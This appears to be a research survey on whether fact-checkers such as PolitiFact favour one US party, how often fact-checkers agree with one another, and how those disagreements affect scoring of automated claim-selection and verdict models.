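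Republicans received an estimated 0.033 more checks a year than Democrats (the coefficient b), or about one extra check every 30 years, and the difference was not statistically significant. Allowing for differences between states and years barely changed this estimate. Leaders received about two extra checks a year, and members with more press coverage also received more. In a separate exploratory analysis, being both a Republican and a leader predicted fewer checks, perhaps because many Democratic senators ran for president in 2020.

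This is good evidence against a large party effect in Congress, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from −0.094 to 0.160. The average member received 0.38 checks a year, so the interval includes effects ranging from about 25% of that average against Democrats to 42% against Republicans. Equal numbers of checks would not prove even-handedness, because the parties may make false claims at different rates. The controls for toxic posts and poor links are only rough substitutes for knowing how many false claims each member made.

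The study covers only members of Congress, so it excludes presidents, governors and cabinet secretaries. Trump was president for three of the four years, and the data include no checks of his claims. But NewsBusters includes the president and his appointees, most of whom come from his own side. Both sets of results can therefore be right. Greene and colleagues also counted checks, not ratings, so they could not test whether PolitiFact judged the parties' claims by the same standard.

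Greene and colleagues did establish that PolitiFact concentrates its checks on a few politicians. A fifth of the members of Congress received 90% of the checks, and most received none. Sanders alone received more than all the members from 22 states combined. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may do badly on the kinds of claims less prominent members make.

### Who is named in a claim

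In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) searched for the names of 3,703 politicians in 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, had rated between 2008 and 2023. They report that false statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans.

The person named in a claim is often its target, so this finding does not necessarily mean that fact-checkers are harder on Democrats. One statement in the data alleged that John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, had rigged the polls. The researchers counted it as a false statement mentioning a Democrat, though it attacked him. If politicians mostly name their opponents, a fact-checker that rejects many Republican claims will end up with many false statements that mention Democrats. In the PolitiFact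 part of the data, 8,053 statements came from Republican politicians and 5,640 from Democratic ones.

The two headline percentages are changes in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 8% of true statements mentioned Democrats, 88% higher odds would mean about 14% of false ones did. The headline figures apply to statements checked at election time, because the researchers' equation lets the effect change as an election approaches. At the average distance from an election, 11.6 months, the same equation gives 80% higher odds for Democrats but only about 9% lower odds for Republicans.

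The result for Republicans is also fragile in other ways. When Chuai and colleagues controlled for the speaker's party, the 26.5% fell to 15%. The result disappeared when they compared true and false statements matched on the speaker's party, the year, the length and several other features. The result for Democrats shrank to 69% and 59% in those tests but remained statistically significant.

False statements that mention Democrats are over-represented in the published fact-checks. False attacks on Democrats may be more common than false attacks on Republicans, or fact-checkers may be more likely to check them. Chuai and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these explanations, and that doing so would probably require a representative sample of all misinformation in circulation.

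### Inferring motives from the ratings

The economists Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, tried to infer a fact-checker's preferences from what it publishes. They used PolitiFact's output during Barack Obama's first term (January 2009 to January 2013). PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. It rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones false, if Half True counts as false.

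In their model, a Republican and a Democrat disagree about an issue, and one or both have a true fact to cite. A politician without one can either admit it and lose the election or invent one. When both cite a fact, true or invented, the fact-checker has time to check only one. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and also damages their reputation, which the economists call the shame cost.

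An impartial checker that only wants to catch falsehoods would check only Republicans if their facts were more often false. Republicans would then stop inventing facts, because they would be caught every time. Democrats, unchecked, would invent facts freely, and the checker would switch to them. The situation is stable only when each party's facts are equally likely to be false. An impartial checker may still check one party more often, if that party more often lacks a true fact and the shame of being caught is too weak to restrain both. But it should find the same share of each party's checked facts to be false, and PolitiFact found different shares.

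A checker with a weak lean towards Republicans gains slightly more from catching a Democrat. If both sides invented facts equally often, it would check only Democrats, so it is willing to check either side only if Democrats' facts are false less often. Democrats therefore end up with the better record. If Republicans also lack true facts more often and the shame cost is low, the checker also checks Republicans more, which is the pattern in PolitiFact's data. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois suggest that PolitiFact may have such a lean because its readers are mostly on the left and probably hear more false claims from Democrats.

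A checker with a strong lean towards Democrats wants to catch Republicans' falsehoods and confirm Democrats' true claims. It checks a Republican only if a falsehood is likely enough to make the check as rewarding as confirming a Democrat's claim. Republicans can therefore have the higher share of falsehoods, and they can also be checked more often if the shame cost is low.

Some made-up numbers show how similar the results can look. Suppose Republicans lack a true fact in 40% of disputes, Democrats lack one in 30%, and both have one in the remaining 30%. The shame cost is a tenth of the value of winning. For the weak lean, catching a Democrat is worth 1.2 times as much as catching a Republican. For the strong lean, confirming a Democrat's true claim is worth 0.55 times as much as catching a Republican. The model's formulas then give these results:

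| Checker | Share of checks on Republicans | Republicans' checked claims that are false | Democrats' checked claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 71% | 33% | 33% |
| Weak lean to Republicans | 69% | 38% | 31% |
| Strong lean to Democrats | 69% | 38% | 31% |

The last two checkers favour opposite parties, but their published ratings match to the nearest percentage point, so a critic could not tell them apart from the ratings alone. The model does rule out a strong lean towards Republicans, because no inputs with that lean produce PolitiFact's pattern.

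The case against an impartial checker depends on the model's assumptions, which weakens it. The model assumes that at least one politician in each dispute has a true fact, so the two parties' shares of falsehoods cannot add up to more than 100%. PolitiFact's add up to 125%, so the model can be informative about the direction of the gap but cannot reproduce the actual figures. The model also assumes that politicians lie less when they expect more checks. If they did not, an impartial checker could keep finding more falsehoods in the less accurate party. The checker in the model also cannot pick out the most doubtful claims within each party, which is much of what PolitiFact says it does.

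### The missing denominator

The number of fact-checks each party receives can show bias only when compared with what each party said. NewsBusters' *123 to 4* compares how many times news organisations fact-checked Trump's 2026 State of the Union address and Abigail Spanberger's Democratic response, but acknowledges that Trump spoke for much longer. PolitiFact checked nine of Trump's claims and three of Spanberger's. truth-bot identified 182 check-worthy claims in Trump's address, so PolitiFact checked about 5% of them. If Spanberger made fewer than about 60 such claims, PolitiFact checked a larger share of hers.

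The same problem affects the ratings. In NewsBusters' 2025 count, Republicans had 110 claims on the false side and 20 others, while Democrats had 13 and 32. Even if every rating was correct, these numbers could arise whether or not PolitiFact checked the same share of each party's false claims. If Republican officials made 11,000 false claims in those months and Democratic officials made 1,300, PolitiFact checked 1% of each party's. If each party's officials made 5,000, it checked 2.2% of the Republicans' and 0.26% of the Democrats', a more than eightfold difference.

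If a claim's party did not affect PolitiFact's chance of selecting it, whether the claim was true or false, then Republicans must have made about 8.5 times as many false claims as Democrats but only about five eighths as many true or half-true ones. The second ratio is harder to believe, because Republicans held the presidency and filled the cabinet and so probably made more public claims of every kind. If PolitiFact checked the party in power more often, it should have given Republicans more true ratings as well. If it was looking for misinformation, that might explain why it passed over true Republican claims, but it would then have passed over true Democratic ones too.

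Reporters may pick claims that sound doubtful regardless of party, and the Democrats' doubtful-sounding claims may more often turn out to be right. Or reporters may look for different things in each party, perhaps without noticing.

To find out, a researcher would need to list every checkable claim that officials from both parties made in a fixed set of speeches, interviews and posts, and mark the ones PolitiFact selected. People who did not know the speaker's party would then check a random sample of the rest. About 400 randomly chosen claims per party would be enough to estimate each party's base rate to within five percentage points. The researcher should also compare claims that reached audiences of similar size, since a fact-checker has good reason to prioritize a president's claims over a backbencher's. Greene and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers help by recording the statements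 they considered and how they decided which were checkable, and by checking a random sample of members of Congress.

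## How often human fact-checkers disagree

Any estimate of a party's base rate depends on who does the checking, since two careful people can rate the same claim differently. Fact-checkers disagree far more often about which claims to check than about the verdicts. If outlets rarely choose the same claims, whether a model's choices look odd can depend on which outlet they are compared with. Even a perfect model will sometimes appear wrong if outlets reach different verdicts.

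### Choosing different claims

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker, a column that gave inaccurate statements one to four "Pinocchios". Only about one statement in ten was checked by both outlets. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reused Lim's data in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. Their *Matching claims appendix* lists 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 Post checks of 2016 presidential candidates, with 77 statements in common. PolitiFact therefore checked 24% of the statements the Post checked, and the Post checked 7% of those PolitiFact checked.

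Two outlets with small staffs would check few of the same claims even if they had similar ideas about what matters. If the candidates made 10,000 checkable claims, outlets choosing at random would have shared about 38, and the actual overlap of 77 would be about twice the chance level. If the candidates made 50,000, outlets choosing at random would have shared about eight, and 77 would be about ten times the chance level. Without a count of the claims that neither outlet checked, the overlap can't show how similar their judgment is.

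A single debate allows a fairer comparison, because every outlet hears the same claims. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) describes a count by the Duke Reporters' Lab of fact-checks of the second Trump–Clinton debate. Seven news organisations checked 81 different claims during the debate or immediately afterwards, but only 24 of those claims (30%) were checked by more than one outlet. Six outlets debunked Trump's claim that he had opposed the Iraq War from the beginning. The count left out checks that appeared much later, so the eventual overlap was probably larger.

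Outlets overlap more in the claims they check when one of them tries to check everything. During Trump's first term, the Washington Post built a database of 30,573 of his false or misleading statements. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, 2023) searched it for 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4% of them. They also searched for a random 100 of PolitiFact's Trump checks at two outlets that choose claims more narrowly or by reader interest. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of them and Snopes eight.

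Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claims. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) contains 113,762 different claims from 39 organisations that publish in English. Only 2,977 of them (2.6%) had been checked by more than one organisation, although the matching software probably missed some pairs. A selection model that leaves out most of the claims PolitiFact chose may therefore be doing no worse than another newsroom would.

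### Different verdicts on the same claim

Lim's comparison of verdicts from PolitiFact and the Post first circulated as a working paper. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for claims that both outlets had rated, and describes this as much lower than social scientists accept when two people code the same data. In the published version, the outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the Half True or Mostly False range. According to Altuncu and colleagues, they agreed on 49 of the 77 statements both had rated, or 64%.

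The Duke researchers found disagreement on three of their 24 shared debate claims. In one, Trump said that Bill Clinton had been impeached, lost his law licence and paid an $850,000 fine to Paula Jones. Politico said Trump was wrong because the payment was a settlement, not a fine. The New York Times rated the statement "mostly accurate" because the rest of it was right. Both outlets reported the same facts but weighed them differently. They also split over Trump's claim that Hillary Clinton deleted 33,000 emails after getting a subpoena. Politico called it misleading because she had ordered the deletion before the subpoena arrived. The Times called it mostly true without mentioning that detail, and PolitiFact rated it Half True.

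Fact-checkers agreed much more often about campaign advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012 that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post had checked. Agreement ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on which outlets were compared, which implies about three disagreements in 150 claims.

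Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, reached a gloomier conclusion about the same three organisations. They compared what each had published about whether the climate is changing, how much influence racism has and how much harm the national debt does. The sites differed substantially in the questions they asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact examined racism. The study compared the sites by topic, so some of the differences may arise because they checked different sentences. But a reader who wants to know whether the debt is dangerous could still get a different impression from each site.

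There is less evidence from outside the United States. Altuncu and colleagues cite a study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential election. Their verdicts agreed in 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks (68%), which is close to Lim's figure.

### How the figure moves from 70% to nearly 100%

Much of the gap between these studies comes from how the researchers measured agreement. An early version of Lim's paper led to headlines saying that fact-checkers could not agree on what was true. Its most striking number was that about 15 of 71 pairs of ratings were "completely opposite". Poynter (2017) explained that Lim had put both outlets' ratings on a five-point scale and then cut each scale in two. PolitiFact's Half True and the Post's Two Pinocchios fell on the favourable side, and everything worse fell on the other. A Mostly False from PolitiFact and Two Pinocchios from the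 Post therefore counted as opposite, although Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, thought the two ratings could be equivalent. No pair combined one outlet's top rating with either of the other's two lowest.

The communication scholar Michelle Amazeen, who had studied the 2008 and 2012 advertisements, treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same. She grouped the middle ratings that Lim had separated, which hid small differences in severity. This approach makes high agreement easy to reach. If two outlets each call 95% of claims inaccurate, they will agree on about 90% of them by chance.

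Lee and colleagues compared 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. They used software to pair claims that shared enough distinctive words, which gave 749 matches. Snopes and PolitiFact had given identical ratings in 521 of them (69.6%). Merging True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False raised agreement only to 74.2%.

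The researchers then read the 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by why the ratings differed. The table applies those reasons one at a time.

| Treatment of the matched pairs | Counted as agreeing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Require the same rating | 521 of 749 | 69.6% |
| Remove 57 pairs whose claims differed in a key detail | 521 of 692 | 75.3% |
| Also accept 98 differences caused by Snopes's extra labels | 619 of 692 | 89.5% |
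| Also accept 13 differences caused by timing | 632 of 692 | 91.3% |
| Also accept 59 differences in focus | 691 of 692 | 99.9% |

The early adjustments are reasonable. The software had matched a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot with a claim that only one did, so opposite ratings were correct. Snopes also uses labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as Satire and Miscaptioned. In a typical case where the ratings differed because of timing, Snopes rated a rumour about the rapper DMX's COVID-19 vaccination Unproven, and PolitiFact rated it False three days later.

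Setting aside differences in focus is harder to justify. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. This is a small but real disagreement about how much credit a wrong claim deserves. The one pair that Lee and colleagues counted as a contradiction also depended on interpretation, namely whether Ben Carson had meant immigrants or all Americans when he wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. If differences in focus count as disagreements, the agreement rate is about 91%.

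Even that figure could be too high or too low. When Lee and colleagues tested their matching rule on Lim's hand-labelled data, a quarter of its matches were wrong. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would contain two different claims. The researchers found 57 such pairs, but they read only the pairs with different ratings, and a review limited to those can only raise the agreement rate. Others may remain among the 521 agreements, because two unrelated claims that are both rated False look like a match.

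The finding that fact-checkers almost never reverse each other is better supported. Markowitz and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.45, between the severity ratings that PolitiFact and the Post gave Trump's statements, but most differences were a single step. In one of the wider gaps, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's boast of having won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had received one for donating land. The Post's database contained no true statements, so the researchers could check for reversals in only one direction. They searched it for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True and found only one, but they searched by exact wording and might have missed some.

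This comparison cannot continue because, according to *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the Post dropped the Fact Checker column after its longtime writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025.

### One inflation claim, several periods

Disagreements can arise even when no one gets a number wrong, as happened with Trump's remarks on inflation in the 2026 State of the Union address. He said his administration had brought core inflation to its lowest level in more than five years, and that it was "down to 1.7%" in the last three months of 2025. truth-bot's models disagreed about which of his terms the five-year claim referred to, and journalists differed over the 1.7% claim.

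AllSides' *Fact Checking President Trump's 2026 State of the Union Address* (2026), a roundup by a site that rates the political lean of news outlets, reports that Breitbart, on the right, judged the 1.7% figure true for that quarter. The BBC instead gave the 12-month inflation rate, 2.4%. Medill on the Hill, a newsroom at Northwestern University's journalism school, rated the passage False, partly because inflation for 2025 was 2.6%. PolitiFact's article, *Fact-checking Donald Trump on inflation rate at State of the Union* (Jacobson, 2026), checked other sentences. It used the 2.4% annual rise in prices to reject Trump's claims that inflation was "plummeting" and that he had inherited "record levels".

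If the quarterly figure is right, an annual rate can show that Trump picked a flattering period, which would support a rating of Misleading, but it cannot show that the figure is false. A model that answered True would be scored correct against Breitbart's verdict and wrong against Medill's.

In this example the outlet on the right chose the period that helped the Republican president. One case can't establish a pattern, and Breitbart and the BBC largely agreed on another claim from the speech, that "zero illegal aliens" had been admitted in nine months. But AllSides found that most of the fact-checking came from outlets it places on the left. The Times checked 29 of Trump's statements and the BBC seven, while Breitbart published two checks. Reference verdicts drawn from whatever fact-checks are available would mostly reflect the habits of the outlets on the left.

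### Experts working from the same instructions

Newsrooms use different scales and house rules, but recent studies suggest that giving people the same instructions improves agreement less than one would hope.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge claims taken from AI-written answers about the news. The specialists had only two options and were told to choose "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted a claim. Their agreement on the final test set was 0.39 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to read the claims. One example was the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, which experts would judge differently depending on whether they required a count of states or accepted a general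 impression.

Experts in the same project reached an agreement score of 0.72 when judging whether an answer was politically neutral, which sounds harder than judging facts. For neutrality, they followed a detailed flowchart that sorted questions by type and gave rules for each. More detailed rules might also improve agreement on facts, but partly by dictating answers to questions on which reasonable people differ.

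Giving experts the same evidence does not eliminate disagreement. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged each of five claims using the same research abstracts, and agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. The sample is tiny and the claims were medical, but political claims are unlikely to be easier to judge. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time on posts from X.

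### Scoring a model when the reference verdicts disagree

A simple calculation shows how disagreement limits measured accuracy. Suppose two fact-checkers rate claims true or false, each is right with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two fact-checkers rate claims as true or false, are equally accurate, and make errors independently, then agreeing on 70% of claims means each is right about 82% of the time. A model that was always right would match either fact-checker on only about 82% of claims. A model that was as accurate as the fact-checkers, and whose errors were independent of theirs, would match either one on 70%. A researcher who saw that 70% score might wrongly conclude that the model was much worse than a human.

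Real fact-checkers read each other's work (PolitiFact cited Snopes in its article on DMX, for example), so they probably share some mistakes. If they do, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. A model can also score above the limit by learning one outlet's habits. A model that matches PolitiFact 95% of the time might be very accurate, or it might have learned to grade like PolitiFact.

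Disagreement among fact-checkers can also make a model seem biased when it treats both parties alike. Suppose a model matches the reference verdict on 95% of clear claims and 65% of ambiguous ones, whichever party made them. If 20% of party A's claims are ambiguous and 50% of party B's are, the model matches the verdict on 89% of A's claims and 80% of B's. Before treating the gap as evidence of bias, an auditor should check whether human fact-checkers also disagree more about B's claims.

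The share of faulty or uncertain human labels varies by dataset. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into clear model errors, mistakes in the human labels, and debatable cases that the guidelines did not settle. It concludes that on some datasets, faulty or uncertain labels alone could explain differences between systems of less than about five percentage points. A partisan gap of that size could have the same cause and would need to be interpreted with caution.

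Wilde and colleagues tried to measure how many of their AI judge's apparent errors were real. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and human experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim had an identifiable problem, such as saying that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Including the "false" verdicts that the experts had already agreed with, about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

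That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it was. The guidelines told raters to mark ambiguous claims true, so some of those mismatches were errors in applying the standard, even if the judge had sensible reasons for calling the claims false. For a politician whose ambiguous claims keep getting labelled false, it may not matter much whether the cause is a factual mistake or an overly strict standard.

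It is better to keep each human rater's verdict and report both how often the model agrees with each rater and how often the raters agree with one another on the same claims. Scoring models only on claims where every rater agreed gives a cleaner test of factual knowledge, but it removes the borderline claims, where a partisan lean could most easily affect the verdict.

Not all raters have to be professionals. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three fact-checkers research 207 news articles and asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers from each side of politics correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. Such a panel could provide a second reference verdict that is less open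 to accusations of liberal bias, although claims that depend on obscure statistics would probably still need an expert.

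## Tests of how models select claims

A model's score for selecting claims, like its score for verdicts, depends on who supplied the labels it is compared with. Researchers have used labels from people paid to say which sentences deserve checking, and labels that record what fact-checking organisations checked.

### Who labels the sentences

ClaimBuster's debate sentences have labels of the first kind. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the 405 participants were trained and tested. The instructions defined a check-worthy sentence as a factual claim whose truth the general public would want to know about.

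Each participant first practised on 40 sentences with explanations from three experts. After that, about one sentence in ten was a hidden test that the experts had already labelled. The researchers relied on the 101 participants who did best on these tests, 86 of whom were students. Most sentences got their final label from two or three of these 101 participants.

This procedure makes the labels more consistent but narrows the range of opinion behind them. Allein and Moens object in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) that the definition refers to the general public while the hidden tests reward agreement with three experts. Arslan and colleagues reported the participants' professions but not their politics. In the finished data, Democratic candidates had the most check-worthy sentences and Republican candidates the most non-factual ones. The candidates may have talked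 differently, or the labellers may have found one side's claims more interesting.

CheckThat! is an annual contest for fact-checking software that began in 2018. Its organisers at first labelled sentences in transcripts of US debates and Trump speeches as check-worthy if FactCheck.org had checked them. All other sentences counted as not worth checking, whatever FactCheck.org's reason for passing over them. *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data* (Ivanov, Koychev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the 2016 vice-presidential debate. Tim Kaine said in one sentence that the Clinton Foundation was one of the world's highest-rated charities, and in another that it provided AIDS drugs to about 11.5 million people. Only the second sentence is labelled check-worthy.

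According to Allein and Moens, FactCheck.org's staff ask a speaker for evidence when a claim looks doubtful, and they publish nothing if the evidence is good. Claims that pass this first check are therefore labelled "unworthy". A model trained on such labels partly learns to guess which claims are false before seeing any evidence.

*A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues, 2019) combined the choices of nine news organisations, which together had checked 880 of 5,415 sentences from four debates in 2016. Only one sentence was checked by all nine. The inputs to the paper's model included who was speaking and whether the sentence named the opponent. A model that uses the speaker's identity can learn that one candidate is checked more often and then favour that candidate's sentences for selection, regardless of their content.

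### How the contests rank systems

In the early contests, each system ranked a transcript's sentences from most to least check-worthy and was scored by mean average precision. If a transcript has three check-worthy sentences and a system ranks them first, fourth and tenth, the share of sentences up to each of those positions that are check-worthy is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10. Their average, 0.6, is the system's average precision for that transcript, and the mean over all transcripts is its score.

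By this measure, the best systems scored 0.133 in 2018 and 0.166 in 2019. The 2019 winner scored much higher on speeches (0.250) than on debates (0.054), although viewers are most likely to compare how a checker treats two rivals when it covers a debate.

By 2024 the contest had changed to a yes-or-no decision, scored by F1 for the check-worthy class. CheckThat! Lab's *Task 1* required systems to judge each item on its text alone. Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation*, report that 26 teams entered the English part. The winner scored 0.802, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.307.

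The rise from 0.166 to 0.802 does not measure progress, because both the scoring and the labels changed. In 2024 the English training data came from ClaimBuster's participants instead of FactCheck.org. About 26% of the 2024 test sentences were check-worthy, compared with about 2.5% of the sentences in the 2019 data. Matching trained students who apply a fixed definition is probably also easier than predicting what a newsroom will choose. When Gencheva and colleagues tested ClaimBuster on their nine outlets' choices, its mean average precision was 0.317. Their own model, trained on those choices, scored 0.427, and a random order scored 0.164.

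The rankings also depend on very few sentences. The 2024 English test had 341 sentences, of which 88 were check-worthy. The top two systems scored 0.802 and 0.796, so one or two different answers could have reversed their order.

### Trump's share of the labels

Allein and Moens counted sentences by speaker in the 2019 contest data. Trump spoke 10,363 of the sentences (44.10%) and 398 of those labeled check-worthy (69.10%), so 3.84% of his sentences were labeled check-worthy. These figures imply totals of about 23,500 sentences and 576 check-worthy labels. Everyone else therefore had about 178 labels on 13,100 sentences, a rate of about 1.4%.

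That comparison exaggerates the difference between Trump and other politicians, because "everyone else" includes debate moderators, who rarely make claims that anyone checks. The table separates the politicians Allein and Moens name.

| Speakers | Sentences | Labelled check-worthy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 10,363 | 398 | 3.8% |
| Six Democrats (counting Bernie Sanders) | 4,680 | 109 | 2.3% |
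| Eight other Republicans | 3,244 | 56 | 1.7% |
| Everyone else, including moderators | about 5,200 | about 13 | 0.2% |

Trump's rate was a little under twice the 2.1% rate of the other listed politicians. Without him, the Democrats had a higher rate than the Republicans. Individuals differed more than the parties did. Kaine's rate was 3.17% and Ted Cruz's was 3.04%, but John Kasich's was 0.62%. A model trained on these data would learn more about Trump than about Republicans in general.

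He accounts for a large share of the sentences because the organisers included many of his speeches and few by anyone else. His higher rate is harder to explain, and a model could be learning any of three things from it.

The model could be learning Trump's style. When a FactCheck.org comment covered several sentences, the organisers labelled each one check-worthy. Allein and Moens quote a passage in which Trump said four times in a row that "they" didn't know something (the location, the time, the year, anything). All of those sentences count as check-worthy, although another speaker might have made the same point in one. According to the *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018), the organisers also labelled every instance of a checked claim, because fact-checkers comment on only one. A politician who repeats a checked claim therefore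 gets more labels than one who makes it once.

The model could be learning Trump's record of making false claims. FactCheck.org drops claims that hold up, so even if its staff question everyone equally, a speaker who makes more false claims will have more labels. A higher rate for Trump would then be justified, although the model might also over-select true claims that he phrased like his false ones.

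The model could instead be learning what FactCheck.org was paying attention to. The organisation concentrates on presidential candidates in presidential election years, and a president's press conference probably gets closer scrutiny than a primary debate with ten candidates. Timing had a similar effect on ClaimBuster's labels, since participants marked recent candidates' sentences as check-worthy more often than earlier candidates' sentences.

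All three probably contribute, and the labels alone are not enough to separate them. Ivanov and colleagues offer a little evidence about style. For Trump's sentences alone, a model given only the recordings ranked them slightly better than one given the transcript (0.343 against 0.327). Recognising his voice couldn't have helped, because every sentence was his. His delivery may therefore give some clue to which of his claims fact-checkers choose, although audio models also pick up words, and the margin is small.

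Their data, adapted from the 2021 contest, also show how much one speaker can dominate a test. Trump spoke 278 of the 291 check-worthy sentences in the test set. A system that found all of his but missed everyone else's would still have found 96% of the total.

### Whether the task is too subjective to automate

Allein and Moens conclude that selecting check-worthy claims is too subjective for a model to do objectively. Fact-checkers skip statements that are obviously true, so they have to form an impression of whether a claim is true before they check it. That impression depends on what they already know, how much they trust the speaker and even how easily the sentence reads. Fact-checking organisations also have different priorities. Snopes follows its readers' interests, while Full Fact, a British organisation, looks for topics of national importance. A claim can also stop being worth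 checking when the news moves on, so there is no stable right answer for a model to learn.

Other researchers share some of these doubts. *AFaCTA* (2024) calls the definition of check-worthiness more arbitrary than that of a factual claim. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) describes a study in which labellers with a background in natural science agreed with one another about what was check-worthy, while those from the humanities and medicine agreed less.

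The best approach is to separate whether a claim can be checked from whether it is important. *Towards Automated Factchecking* labels only the first. A publisher can then choose among the checkable claims at random or by a published rule. Choosing the rule is still a political judgment, but people can debate it openly, and anyone can rerun the software to see whether it followed the rule. *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (Kartal, Kutlu and Guvenen, 2020) suggests asking labellers for their reasons, which would help in writing such a rule.

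Agreement among labellers gives the reply some support. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) lists agreement figures for several datasets. Labellers of US governors' speeches reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a sentence contained a verifiable claim. Agreement on check-worthiness was lower for environmental claims (0.47) and news about COVID-19 (about 0.41), but it was 0.70 for tweets about COVID-19, so low agreement isn't inevitable. The figures use different statistics, so small differences mean little.

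In 2020, Allein and Moens thought that checking every factual claim would take too much computing. That objection has since weakened, because a single language model can now extract and check the claims in a whole State of the Union address. A publisher still has to decide which results to show readers, and someone has to distinguish factual claims from opinions. The labellers of the governors' speeches counted "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" as a verifiable claim. All three models that Majer and Šnajder tested classified it as not verifiable, however detailed the instructions were. The sentence can be read as a promise, which can't be checked yet, or as a claim that earlier governments had failed to fix the roads.

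### How language models have done

Early results were poor. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers*, tested models including GPT-3.5 on 195 tweets without giving them any worked examples. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.38, compared with 0.70 for the best system trained for the task.

Majer and Šnajder gave models the guidelines that the human labellers had used. On ClaimBuster's sentences, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.81 when asked only whether a sentence was check-worthy, and 0.93 with the full guidelines and examples. On environmental claims, however, its score rose from 0.42 with the bare question to 0.77 with a short definition, then fell to 0.60 with the full guidelines. The ClaimBuster scores may overstate the model's ability, because the dataset has been public for years and Majer and Šnajder suspect that the GPT models had seen it in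 training.

Majer and Šnajder also tested whether it helps to tell the model who is speaking. They added the speaker's name, party and title to ClaimBuster's sentences, along with a rating of each sentence's emotional tone. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose or fell by about one point at most, while Llama 3, a much smaller model from Meta, improved by 7 to 10 points. They note that such information could introduce bias, but they published only overall scores, so it is unclear whether either model began to select more of one party's sentences.

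Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024) won the 2024 contest with a version of Meta's Llama 2 that they had trained further on the contest's data, as described in *FactFinders at CheckThat! 2024*. They noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same sentence and prompt, so they ran it five times and took the majority answer. All five answers matched for about 94% of test sentences. The labels were unstable for about 22 of the 341 sentences, a quarter of the number that were check-worthy. Agreement fell further with more runs before levelling off after 11 or 12. They concluded that this inconsistency casts doubt on using language models for classification in general.

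Retraining the model also changed its score. Three versions trained in the same way averaged 0.82. The range within one standard deviation of that average, 0.801 to 0.839, is about as wide as the gap between first and sixth place in the contest.

Random instability would not favour either party over many speeches, but it can matter in a single debate. Suppose two candidates each speak 500 sentences, of which 6.4%, or 32 per candidate, are unstable. If each unstable sentence has an even chance of selection on a given run, the candidates could easily differ by up to eight selected claims by chance. A critic who ran the software only once might mistake that difference for bias.

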